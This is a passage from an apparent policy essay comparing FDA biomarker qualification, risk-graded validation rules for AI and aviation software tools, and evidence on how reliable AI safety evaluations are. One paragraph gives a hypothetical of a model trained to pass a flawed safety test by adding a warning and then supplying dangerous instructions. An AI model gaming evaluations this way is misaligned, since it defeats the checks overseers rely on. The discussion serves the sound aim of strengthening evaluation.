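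The FDA considered the added risk to volunteers minimal because researchers would keep using the standard tests. That is mostly convincing, but the agency also hoped that the more sensitive biomarker panel would give researchers the confidence to raise doses. Researchers often keep doses far below those that injured animals, and may never reach one that works. If they went higher because of the panel, volunteers would be relying on it to detect harm from the extra dose.

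Two other conditions limit this danger. The planned doses should be unlikely to injure the kidneys, and animal studies should show that the damage is reversible and comes with a rise in at least one of the six proteins. The word "alongside" would not have been enough by itself, but with these conditions the evidence seems adequate for the use.

### The harder step to individual patients

C-Path is now seeking a wider use, with a panel of eight markers. The panel would support decisions about individuals in early trials in adults with good kidney function, including those with other illnesses. In December 2024 the FDA accepted the plan for gathering the evidence, which does not qualify the panel. Its reply, the *Drug Development Tool Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024), shows how much more the new use requires.

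Many of the agency's questions were about measurement. For a protein called KIM-1, repeated measurements of the same samples varied by up to about 16%. Random errors partly cancel out in a group, so a 16% error in one reading shrinks to about 4% in the average of 16 people, but a doctor deciding whether one volunteer should stop taking a drug can't average across people. Storage was another source of error. During the 44 months for which the applicants considered frozen KIM-1 samples stable, some readings drifted as far as 40% above or 60% below their starting values. Averaging would not remove this error if all the samples drifted the same way.

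The applicants had also stored some samples for up to 46 months before measuring another protein, clusterin, although it was stable for only three months in their own study. The FDA asked them to justify using those samples and to assess whether the combined errors could push a healthy person's result over a threshold or hide an injury. It also asked which other drugs and illnesses might interfere with the tests, which is often a problem with patients but seldom with healthy volunteers.

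Wider use also requires broader data, which have been slow to arrive. In a May 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026), the FDA asked companies and academics to share results for the six original proteins. It wanted to know the proteins' expected range in different groups of people, how quickly they change, and how well they predict injury compared with conventional tests. These basic questions were still open almost eight years after qualification. Companies often regard such data as exploratory and don't send them to the agency.

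A narrow qualification lets companies use a biomarker but doesn't require them to share what they learn. If the FDA required users to report their results, it would be easier to qualify the biomarker for wider uses, though some companies might then avoid using it.

### Kidney volume, from choosing patients to judging drugs

Autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease is an inherited illness in which cysts slowly enlarge the kidneys. Patients can have normal kidney function for decades while the cysts grow, and kidney failure, when it happens, usually comes in the mid to late fifties. A trial that followed 30-year-olds until kidney failure would be impractically long. Total kidney volume, which doctors measure with a scan, changes much earlier.

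A consortium organised by C-Path wanted to use kidney volume as a surrogate endpoint, but it first applied to use the measurement for enrichment. The FDA's medical reviewer, Thompson (2015), described the surrogate endpoint as the consortium's "ultimate goal" in *Clinical Review of PKD Outcomes Consortium biomarker qualification submission*. The FDA's *Biomarker Letter of Support* (2015), issued that April, still called the measurement "exploratory". By September 2016 the FDA had published its final guidance, *Qualification of Biomarker Total Kidney Volume* (2016).

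The guidance lets researchers use kidney volume at the start of a trial, along with age and kidney function, to choose patients aged 12 or over. They use these measures to look for patients at high risk of a confirmed 30% fall in filtration rate, an estimate of how quickly the kidneys clean the blood.

The consortium had pooled records of 2,355 patients from three registries and two long-term studies. More than half lacked a measurement needed for the main analysis. The FDA also left out young children and patients with advanced disease because trials were unlikely to enrol them, according to its *Biomarker Qualification Review for Total Kidney Volume*. That left 925 patients, of whom 300 had the 30% fall.

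Adding kidney volume to age and filtration rate improved the predictions modestly. For patients who went on to have the fall in filtration rate, the average predicted risk at three years rose from 15.8% to 18.4%. For the others, it dropped from 14.0% to 12.7%. The FDA used a separate dataset, which it did not publish, to confirm that volume helped prediction. The consortium had also wanted to predict kidney failure, but only 12 of the patients in the FDA's restricted group reached it within three years. The agency left that outcome out of the qualification.

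Even a real improvement in prediction may not make a trial easier to run. The FDA compared the number of patients a trial would have to enrol and screen for one of them to have the 30% fall:

| How researchers choose patients | Enrol | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Age and filtration limits only | 11 | 13 |
| The same limits, plus a kidney volume above 1 litre | 9 | 25 |
| Top half of risk scores, calculated without volume | 8.6 | 17.2 |
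| Top half of risk scores, calculated with volume | 7.8 | 15.6 |

A simple volume cutoff meant two fewer enrolments but 12 more screenings. A risk score that included volume reduced both numbers slightly. Thompson supported qualification but wanted more work on this trade-off. She had also expected the model with kidney volume to predict better how many patients overall would have the fall, but it didn't.

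This evidence was good enough for enrichment because researchers would still measure kidney function before concluding that a drug worked. The main restriction was that the qualified use covered only the scan at the start. Shrinking the kidneys would not count as evidence that a drug worked, because nobody had shown that shrinking them helped.

The FDA has since accepted kidney volume for a more consequential use. According to Yu, Parker and colleagues in *Relationship between Total Kidney Volume and Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, the agency treats it as a "reasonably likely" surrogate endpoint, the kind that can support accelerated approval.

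The enrichment data could not have justified this step, because they showed only that people with larger kidneys tend to lose function sooner, not that a drug that slows kidney growth also protects function. Registries with ten times as many patients would not have shown this either, just as counting more extra heartbeats would not have revealed the danger of encainide to cardiologists. The stepwise strategy can mislead applicants, because "more evidence at each step" sounds like a bigger study when the next use may need a different kind of study.

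A later trial has to supply the evidence the surrogate lacks, but the company may not finish that trial. The FDA also decides case by case whether a surrogate suits a particular drug and group of patients.

Doctors still have reason not to rely on kidney volume when treating one person. Measurements vary too much over short periods for regular scans to show whether a treatment is working, according to *Urine Osmolality Is a Potential Marker of Longer-Term Efficacy of Tolvaptan*. C-Path faces the same difficulty with the kidney proteins. It is still reasonable to accept kidney volume for a trial, where researchers compare averages across many patients.

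### An AI tool that reads liver biopsies

PathAI spent more than five years getting the FDA to qualify AIM-NASH, its liver-biopsy tool. The tool analyses images of liver tissue from patients with MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The European Medicines Agency qualified it for clinical trials in March 2025, and the FDA followed in December. Both agencies require a pathologist to review the tool's reading and remain responsible for the final score.

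The FDA lists two biopsy findings as possible grounds for accelerated approval of a MASH drug: inflammation is gone and scarring is no worse, or scarring has improved and inflammation is no worse. Pathologists often disagree about these features, and their disagreement can hide a drug's effect. At a February 2026 meeting, Felix Baldauf-Lenschen of the imaging company Altis Labs described AIM-NASH as a "secondary reader" that had shown AI could reduce such disagreement, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *Meeting Recap*.

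PathAI had to show that its tool could help pathologists measure biopsy findings reliably. It did not have to prove that a better biopsy leads to a longer life, because the FDA had already accepted those findings for accelerated approval, with the doubts that such approval involves. Researchers can test the narrower claim about measurement without waiting years for patients to develop liver failure.

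Consistency is only part of reliability, though, because a tool that made the same mistake on every slide would reduce disagreement without improving accuracy. A mistake that affected both arms of a trial equally would mostly make a drug's effect harder to see. A more dangerous error would occur if a new drug changed liver tissue in a way that the tool wrongly classified as healing, because the drug would then seem to work when it didn't. At the same meeting, Lauren Brady of the drug company Genmab asked whether an imaging tool validated for one disease or type of drug would stay accurate for another.

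The pathologist's review substitutes for evidence about slides unlike those in the validation studies. This restriction is sensible, but its value depends on when the pathologist sees the tool's answer. Scoring the slide first provides an independent check, but a pathologist who has already seen the answer may be inclined to accept it, especially after hundreds of slides on which the tool was right. Sponsors could test for this by including some slides with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the pathologists correct.

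### Is qualification all or nothing?

Friends of Cancer Research argues that qualification is in practice "all-or-nothing", because an applicant must assemble a complete package of evidence before the FDA formally recognises anything. Only 8 of the programme's 61 projects had succeeded by July 2025. The Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility* quoted Lauren Oliva of the drug company Biogen, who told a briefing in June 2026 that "all of your eggs are in that basket". Rasika Kalamegham of Genentech, her colleague on the working group, added that different organisations usually produce different parts of the evidence. The company that builds an assay can rarely show what the result means for patients.

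The complaint that the FDA demands the highest level of proof for every use is only partly right. The agency qualified the kidney panel based on data from 76 healthy volunteers and 39 cancer patients. Applicants can submit less evidence if they seek a narrower use.

Developers get little formal recognition before the FDA accepts a biomarker. A letter of support, like the one for kidney volume, encourages further research but doesn't commit the FDA to accepting the biomarker. Widening a biomarker's use can also mean restarting the process. C-Path has had to submit a new letter of intent and a new plan for its broader kidney panel, and it still has to submit a full package.

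Friends of Cancer Research suggests that applicants could list the wider uses they expect to seek later and agree with the FDA on the evidence for each. This modest change would not need a new law. With such an agreement, C-Path might have known in 2018 how accurate its assays had to be for decisions about individuals, and could have stored its samples accordingly.

### The four proposed tiers

The group's larger proposal would replace the single decision with four tiers. An applicant could enter at whichever tier its evidence supported, without going through them in order. Congress would have to amend the law, because it currently defines qualification as one decision on a complete package.

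| Tier | What the applicant shows | What the FDA's recognition would permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool validation | The tool measures the biomarker accurately and repeatably | Collecting data in trials, exploratory endpoints, feasibility studies |
| 2. Exploratory recognition | The biology is plausible and there is some early clinical evidence | Exploratory analyses, forming hypotheses, early support for clinical decisions |
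| 3. Development qualification | The biomarker is associated with the outcome that matters | Enrichment and other low- or moderate-risk uses in any programme; riskier uses, such as a "reasonably likely" surrogate, within one programme |
| 4. Full qualification | Broad and consistent analytical and clinical evidence | Use in any programme without proving the case again, including as a surrogate endpoint |

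The first tier would separate proof that a tool measures well from proof that the measurement matters. This would suit companies like PathAI and let a laboratory improve an assay without having to re-establish what the biomarker means.

Tier 3 is less satisfactory because it mixes uses with very different consequences. It would include both choosing patients by kidney volume and approving one company's drug because it slowed kidney growth. Friends of Cancer Research says the evidence required within a tier would still depend on the risk of the use. That is reasonable, but people couldn't judge the strength of the evidence from the tier number alone and would still have to read the context of use.

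The working group had 19 members. Ten worked for drug companies: four for Amgen, two each for Genentech and Biogen, and one each for AstraZeneca and Vertex. The others came from a biotechnology trade association, PathAI, three consulting and policy firms, FNIH, C-Path, and Friends of Cancer Research. Some members came from the organisations behind all three tools described above, so they knew the process well. None was listed as a current FDA employee.

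The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy published its preliminary roadmap for a public workshop on 15 July 2026. The roadmap deals mainly with biomarkers in individual drug applications, not formal qualification. It makes 42 recommendations, which the institute had not yet ranked. Several, including a call for staged evidence, cite the Friends of Cancer Research paper, so the roadmap is not fully independent support for tiers.

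Duke-Margolis's most useful recommendation is that the evidence required for a proposed use should depend on what remains uncertain about that use, and not just on the type of biomarker. When researchers went from choosing patients by kidney volume to judging drugs by it, they already knew how to measure a kidney and that a large one was a bad sign. They needed new evidence on whether a drug's effect on volume predicted its effect on function. For common ways of widening a biomarker's use, Duke-Margolis wants the FDA and others to provide guidance that companies would find more helpful than a tier number, stating what earlier evidence can carry over and what usually has to be new.

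### When a low tier sounds like approval

The main danger of tiers is that people will hear "recognised by the FDA" and forget the limits that come with each tier. A company could cite Tier 2 status to investors, or a doctor could start treating patients based on the result. The proposal encourages some of this by listing early support for clinical decisions among the uses of Tier 2, where the evidence may amount to a plausible mechanism and a few early studies. Suppressing extra heartbeats would have looked like an excellent candidate for Tier 2.

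A provisional status can also last too long. The Pink Sheet reported that Michael Montalto, who now works for Amgen, compared the tiers with accelerated approval. The comparison is fair, but patients took some cancer drugs with accelerated approval for years while the confirming trials remained unfinished. A lower tier should probably expire unless the applicant produces new evidence by an agreed date.

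There is some evidence that drug developers have the opposite problem and may be too cautious about tools the FDA has already accepted. Friends of Cancer Research reports, citing other research, that sponsors rarely use qualified clinical outcome assessments, which measure how patients feel or function, as the main endpoint in trials. FDA reviewers could also reject a drug whose sponsor relied too heavily on a Tier 2 biomarker.

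On balance, the tiers seem worth trying if the FDA names each one after the decision it permits and lists the uses it excludes. "Qualified for choosing trial participants" is harder to misread than "Tier 3". The FDA already did something similar when it wrote that the kidney panel was not qualified for monitoring individual patients. Such wording would matter even more for AI evaluations, because a developer that validated a test for screening could later cite it to support a release, and often no outside reviewer has the power to refuse.

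## Rules that grade models and software tools by the consequence of error

A company seeking to qualify a biomarker negotiates with the FDA over how much evidence the proposed use needs. Some other rules leave less to negotiation. Under these rules, reviewers rate the use on one or two scales, and the grade determines how thoroughly the company must check its tool. If the company later uses the same tool for something riskier, the grade rises.

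### The FDA's seven steps for AI models

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposed a method like this for AI models that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In writing the guidance, the agency's drug center drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions that had AI components, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The guidance doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs, or AI used for office work, such as drafting a submission, if that work has no effect on patients, drug quality or study results.

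The guidance is still a draft. The FDA's web page called it a draft at the end of June 2026, Drug Discovery News listed it as awaiting a final version in July, and none seems to have appeared since.

The AI model in this guidance is a tool for measuring or predicting something, much like a biomarker. An AI evaluation is also such a tool, although the thing it measures is another AI model. The FDA recommends seven steps:

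1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence people will consider.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that its output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the use.

Step 3 grades the overall risk by combining two ratings, and the risk rises with either one. Model influence is how much the AI model's output contributes to the answer, compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA recommends considering both the severity and the likelihood of that outcome.

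Companies rate a model's influence separately from the consequence of an error, and they judge the consequence without regard to how they will use the model. If a doctor will check the model's answer, the company can rate the model's influence lower, but it can't rate a fatal mistake as less serious.

### Sending patients home and filling vials

The FDA works through two hypothetical examples. In one, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so trial participants have always spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company wants an AI model to pick out low-risk participants who can go home. In the other, a manufacturer wants an AI system to check images of every vial of an injectable drug for the right volume.

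| | Monitoring patients | Filling vials |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI model uses | Participants' characteristics and laboratory results before dosing | Images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample of vials from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High: a participant could have the reaction at home, without proper treatment | High: a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
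| Model risk | High | Medium |

The consequence of an error is high in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the second check on the vials. But that check lowers the AI system's influence only for errors the check would catch. If the manufacturer underfills a whole batch, the first few measurements will reveal it. If only one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and staff measure 20, there is a 98% chance that all 20 are fine. For a rare fault like this, the AI system is the only check on nearly every vial, so rating its influence "low" looks too lenient.

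That may not matter if the manufacturer previously relied on samples alone, because the AI system would only add protection, but it would matter if the system replaced workers who had inspected every vial. The FDA's example doesn't cover this possibility, but an applicant rating a real system should consider it.

In the monitoring example, one rating covers two mistakes with very different consequences. If the model labels a low-risk participant high-risk, that person spends an unnecessary night in hospital, but a high-risk participant labeled low-risk could die. If 20 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction, a model with 95% sensitivity would send one of them home. The company should therefore set its standard for sensitivity based on the danger of missing a high-risk participant, and it can tolerate a fair number of unnecessary nights.

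### What a higher grade changes

In step 4, the FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model, but for a high-risk model it may ask for details such as how the company collected and labelled its training data, how it kept the test data separate, and how uncertain the performance figures are. It also expects high-risk models to meet stricter performance criteria. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together, which is the right way to judge a tool like AIM-NASH, whose output a pathologist reviews.

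The FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the agency before carrying it out. Like the Biomarkers Consortium's grid, this lets both sides know the standard before they see the results.

But the FDA doesn't specify how much stricter the criteria should be. Both examples stop after step 3 because the agency considers the later steps too dependent on the details of each drug programme. A company can therefore learn that its model is high-risk but not whether it needs a sensitivity of 95% or 99.9%. The grade makes uses easier to compare, but the company still has to calculate or negotiate a target.

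If the evidence falls short in step 7, the FDA lists five possible responses. The company with the monitoring model could:

- reduce the model's influence, for example by sending participants home only if a doctor independently agrees that they are low-risk
- test the model more rigorously, or train it on more data
- add controls, such as a wearable monitor and a nurse on call
- build a different kind of model
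- give up the use or narrow it, perhaps by letting the model decide only who may leave after 12 hours

Two of these responses, adding evidence and adding controls, make the model's mistakes less likely to hurt someone without changing its accuracy. For example, researchers keep measuring creatinine alongside a new kidney protein.

Unlike the biomarker rule, the two ratings don't account for the harm of not having the tool. A model that helps dying patients get an effective dose could therefore receive the same grade as one that reduces the number of hospital beds a trial needs. Reviewers might still consider the benefit elsewhere, since the FDA weighs benefits against risks when it assesses a drug.

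### The engineering standard behind the two ratings

The FDA based its first three steps on ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models of medical devices. The committee that wrote the standard had physics-based models in mind. Such a model might calculate how far the frame of an artificial heart valve bends with each beat, to predict whether the metal will crack. The model's influence would be high if the manufacturer relied on that calculation alone, and lower if the manufacturer also flexed real valves in a machine millions of times.

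The FDA kept the standard's way of grading a use, even though AI models need different technical checks. Engineers can test whether software solves a physical equation correctly. If the valve calculation matches the laboratory results, physics gives them some reason to trust it for a slightly different valve. There is less reason to trust a model that has learned patterns from patient records when it is used on a new group of patients, so much of the FDA's fourth step concerns data. People can therefore agree on how much proof a use needs before they agree on how to produce it, which is encouraging for AI evaluations, where testing methods change quickly.

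A related approach is now an international guideline for drug modelling. On 29 January 2026, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common technical requirements, adopted *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), known as M15. It covers mathematical and statistical models that predict, for example, how a drug will behave at an untested dose. Under M15, companies also assess a model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision.

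US and European regulators have accepted this kind of grading for drug models in M15, while the FDA's version for AI remains a proposal. The FDA has issued M15 as final guidance, and the European Medicines Agency's human medicines committee adopted it on 23 January, as recorded in EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026). RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, found little difference between the final text and the consultation draft.

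### Aviation's grades for software tools

Aviation grades software tools more precisely. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts a standard called DO-178C as one way to show that an aircraft's software is safe. The standard has developers assign the software a level according to how serious a failure would be, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where its effects would be minor. (A fifth level, E, is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety.)

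Developers also use software tools to write and check the aircraft's software. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify those tools. Qualification aims to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the work the tool replaces, according to a passage of DO-178C quoted in LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*. A tool needs no qualification if people independently verify everything it produces, because nobody is then relying on it.

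For the rest, the required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the level of the aircraft's software and on what the tool does. TQL-1 is the strictest. The grid below combines the grades from the correlation table in FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
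| Produces part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its result justifies dropping or reducing other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, and justifies nothing further | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that writes code can put a new error into an aircraft, but a failure in a tool that checks code matters only when someone else has already made an error. Suppose a code-writing tool makes an error in one module out of 100. If human programmers make errors at the same rate and a checking tool misses one error in 100, only one module in 10,000 is both faulty and missed. The two tools are equally reliable, but the code-writing tool leaves 100 times as many faulty modules, before anyone checks its work.

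The middle row covers checking tools that replace other checks. DO-178C relies on several layers of checking, and *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) compares using a tool this way to removing a filter. For example, if a large program contains 1,000 errors and a tool catches 95% of them, 50 remain. Human reviewers who then catch 80% of those leave 10. If the company drops the human review because the tool's results look good, all 50 remain. The tool would have to catch 99% of the errors to leave only 10 without the review.

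The 1992 version of the standard had a single category for checking tools. The 2011 revision divided it according to how much the company relies on the result, so the requirements can change even for a tool that hasn't. According to the FAA, a company can keep using its old qualification process for an existing checking tool that needs only TQL-5, but should qualify the tool again under the new rules if it now needs TQL-4.

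TQL-4 adds demanding work. Pothon explains that the tool's requirements must describe everything it does, including functions that this user doesn't need, and that someone must verify that the tool meets them. If the records aren't good enough, the company can still qualify the tool at TQL-5, but it can then take credit only for what the tool checks directly. For instance, a tool that checks code against the company's style rules would count only as evidence that the code follows those rules. A biomarker applicant does much the same when it narrows the context of use to fit its evidence.

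DO-330 also divides the work between the company that builds a tool and the company that uses it. Even if the tool is well made, the user has to define what it needs from the tool and test it in the setting where it will run. An AI developer that borrows another group's benchmark has a similar job, because the benchmark may work differently with the developer's own model, settings and grading software.

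### Which kind of tool an AI evaluation resembles

An evaluation normally doesn't change the AI model, so it can't make the model dangerous, but it can fail to detect that the model is dangerous. In this respect it resembles aviation's checking tools. Its grade would then depend on what the developer does after a reassuring result. If the developer still carries out every other planned check, the evaluation belongs in the bottom row of the table. If a low score lets the developer skip specialist testing, the evaluation belongs in the middle row.

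OpenAI's scalable evaluations move to the middle row when its Safety Advisory Group sees low scores and stops without a deep dive. In the FDA's terms, the decision consequence is high either way, but the automated tests have much more influence in this case.

Some evaluations could belong in the top row. If a developer trains a model to score well on a safety test, the test's flaws can shape the model. Suppose the test counts any answer that includes a warning as safe. Training might then produce a model that gives a warning followed by the dangerous instructions. The test would have helped put an error into the product, as a faulty code-writing tool would, and it would also be a poor check because the model had learned to pass it.

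Copying aviation's grades directly would probably be too lenient, though. Aviation can accept moderate standards for a checking tool partly because engineers write aircraft software to a detailed specification, so serious errors should be uncommon before the tool runs. Dangerous abilities in an AI model may not be uncommon, because they can arise as a side effect of making the model more capable in general. A tool that misses 5% of faults lets through 5 faulty items in every 10,000 if 1% are faulty, but 250 if half are. The distinction between the two kinds of checking tool also applies to AI, but the grades would need recalculating from the probability and consequences of a miss.

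### The EU's code for the most capable models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals directly with AI evaluations in its safety and security chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

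The code's clearest distinction is between routine testing and the full assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the market. During development and afterwards, developers can run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they have chosen in advance. Unlike the tests in the full assessment, these don't have to meet the code's quality standard for evaluations. A good score on a light test during training therefore can't replace the full assessment before a first release. This is a stronger protection than OpenAI's framework offers. After release, the light tests matter more, because their results help determine whether the developer reassesses the model in depth.

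The stakes also affect the safety margin, the distance a developer keeps between a model's measured risk and the level the developer considers unacceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for weaknesses in the assessment, including the chance that testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities. A developer with an uncertain test can compensate by acting at a lower score, though this causes more false alarms.

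The code sets the same standard of evaluation for all four risks. Tests in the full assessment must be at least state of the art, reproducible, and valid both within the test and as a guide to behaviour outside it. Testers must also try to match the skill and resources of realistic attackers. A general principle makes the depth of scrutiny, particularly the detail in documents, proportionate to the risk, but the code doesn't set a required sensitivity or require more accurate tests for deadlier risks. Requiring state-of-the-art tests is a weak substitute, because the best available test for a new danger may still be a bad one.

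Signatories must normally have independent outside experts evaluate a model, but they can skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process, or if it meets certain other conditions. To count as similarly safe or safer, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the older one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer must also have found no new route to serious harm and know of no other difference that would increase the risk.

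Here cheap benchmarks help justify skipping expensive testing by outside experts, a use that aviation puts in its middle row. The exemption is reasonable in principle, since the experts would learn little from testing a near-copy of a model they already know. But the benchmarks need better evidence behind them than they would for tracking progress. They should at least have a record of detecting differences that outside experts later confirmed. A saturated benchmark, on which both models score near the top, would be useless for this purpose.

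### The US guidelines on benchmarks

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released draft guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, for automated benchmarks of language models. In these tests, software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. The guidelines are meant to make the tests more valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge", and it took comments until 31 March.

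Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary. Developers therefore have no duty to follow them, whether they use a benchmark to justify releasing a model or to chart progress. Yet *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) observes that benchmark results already inform decisions about deployment.

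The guidelines also cover only automated benchmarks, whereas the FDA's two ratings apply to any evidence behind a decision. The guidelines have little bearing on the red-teaming behind Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example. A developer could follow every recommended practice for its benchmarks and still base a release on red-teaming that nobody had validated.

Voluntary guidelines are a sensible start while testing methods are still changing, because a fixed rule might lock in bad benchmarks. Other organizations could still require the practices when the stakes are high. For example, a government department buying an AI system could require the seller to follow them for any benchmark that replaces another safety test, but let the seller track its own progress however it likes.

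## Whether present AI evaluations could pass a strict validation

NIST's practices would help a seller run a benchmark properly, but the buyer would still need to know whether the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. For a biomarker, the FDA would want evidence that the measurement is accurate (analytical validation) and that it identifies or predicts the clinical condition or outcome of interest (clinical validation).

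Researchers published a fair amount on both questions for AI evaluations in 2025 and 2026. Most of it concerns public benchmarks and chatbots that talk to people about their mental health. Much less concerns the weapons and hacking tests that developers use when deciding whether to release a model, so the published studies are only an indirect guide to those tests.

### Asking the same question three times

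A laboratory checks an assay by measuring the same sample several times. Encarnación and colleagues did something similar with ChatGPT, using 401 questions from two popular benchmarks, BBQ (on social bias) and SafetyBench (on several kinds of safety). They asked each question three times under each of four conditions. The conditions were the chat website and the API (the interface other software uses to reach the model), each with web search on and off. This gave them 4,812 responses from GPT-5.3 Instant.

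In the least consistent condition, the model's answers differed across three runs on 21% of the questions. Some variation is normal because language models generate text partly at random, and a benchmark's total score can stay steady while individual answers change. But a developer that runs each question only once can't tell how much of the score is due to chance.

Turning on web search also cut accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one benchmark it reversed whether the website or the API scored higher. The model refused some questions in one setting that it answered in another. Researchers usually test through the API, while most people use the website. A developer could therefore validate its test on one version of a system and release a different one.

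The number of questions limits precision as well. On a 100-question test, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, even if the model gives the same answers every time. If the cutoff is 60%, the model's true score could be on either side of it. More questions and more runs would fix this at fairly little expense, so repeatability is one of the easier requirements to meet.

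Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools, can go wrong in more ways. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, August 2026) collects several examples. In many of these tests, a second AI model plays the customer the agent is serving. In one set of shopping tasks, changing that model moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. The paper also cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, presumably because the correct response to some requests was to leave the booking alone.

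Caban argues that such errors multiply. If a test loses 30% of its validity through bad tasks, 20% through unrealistic customers and 25% through poor grading, it keeps only 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban concedes that the model is not a theorem, and the three losses aren't measured in the same units, so the arithmetic shouldn't be taken too literally. The model is still a useful warning against checking only the grading.

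### When the graders disagree

Many safety tests need someone to judge whether an answer was harmful. Raw agreement between judges can be very misleading when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are safe. A grader who marks everything "safe" without reading it will agree with a careful expert 95% of the time and catch none of the five dangerous answers. Researchers can correct for this:

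> corrected agreement = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 95%, so the lazy grader scores zero. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a negative score means the graders agreed less often than chance would predict.

Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 (47%) reported no chance-corrected figure. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different failings, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field, and five of the papers had rated nothing. Caban's broader claim that about 80% of the papers used a missing, incomplete or unsuitable statistic is less reliable. When Caban and three AI models each judged whether the papers had misused their statistics, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.55, below the 0.67 that Caban recommends even for exploratory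 work. Caban reports this and rests the argument on the simpler count, on which the four raters reached 0.83.

Caban also proposes a sliding standard for graders: they should reach 0.67 when researchers are exploring what a model can do, 0.70 when they are scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when the result decides whether a model is released. These numbers are conventions, and nobody derived them from the consequences of a wrong release. But the proposal is a rare example of numerical requirements for AI measurement that become stricter as the stakes rise.

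Caban cites three psychiatrists as an example of experts who fall far short, with agreement of 0.087 to 0.295 "and α = −0.203". Those figures come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), and they look different in their original context.

The psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four AI models had given to invented messages about suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and other problems. They used eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to agree on how to apply them. Intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, all below the usual minimum of 0.40. The figure of −0.203 is a different statistic, for the one scale that rated how clearly the answer explained the AI's limits. For all the ratings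 together, that statistic was 0.147, which is poor but not worse than chance.

On the scale for explaining limits, one psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the model suggested professional help and didn't claim to provide therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 96% of those the colleague gave a 4. Both were being consistent, so averaging marks from more psychiatrists wouldn't show which standard was right.

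Jafari and colleagues write that the psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, but their table shows slightly more disagreement about answers that might reinforce hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.602 points against 0.598 for suicidal thoughts. Disagreement was lowest for ADHD, at 0.461, so the psychiatrists still generally disagreed more where more was at stake. These deviations are only about half a point on a five-point scale. The low correlations may partly reflect that most answers were similar in quality, which leaves few real differences for the psychiatrists to agree on. They are still a problem for someone using the ratings to find the few dangerous answers.

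Other groups of graders have done much better:

| Who graded | What they judged | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three psychiatrists | Answers about mental health, on eight broad scales | 0.15 |
| Four raters | How a model interpreted a user's growing delusion | 0.49 |
| The same four raters | How far the model recognised the delusion | 0.76 |
| Practising clinicians | Safety of simulated conversations, using a structured rubric | 0.77 |

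The two middle rows come from *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) and the last from *VERA-MH* (2026). The studies used different statistics, so small differences between the rows mean little. *VERA-MH* attributes part of its success to cutting down the questions and arranging them as a sequence of decisions. This is sensible, but a narrower question can leave out something important. For example, graders would agree almost perfectly on whether an answer includes a crisis phone number, but much less on whether a suicidal reader would call it.

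Even 0.77 is below the 0.80 that Caban wants for release decisions. More worryingly, experts may find it harder to agree on whether a novel weapon plan would work than on whether a chatbot handled a conversation safely. The three experts who gave Anthropic feedback on chemical weapons were too few to show how often such experts agree.

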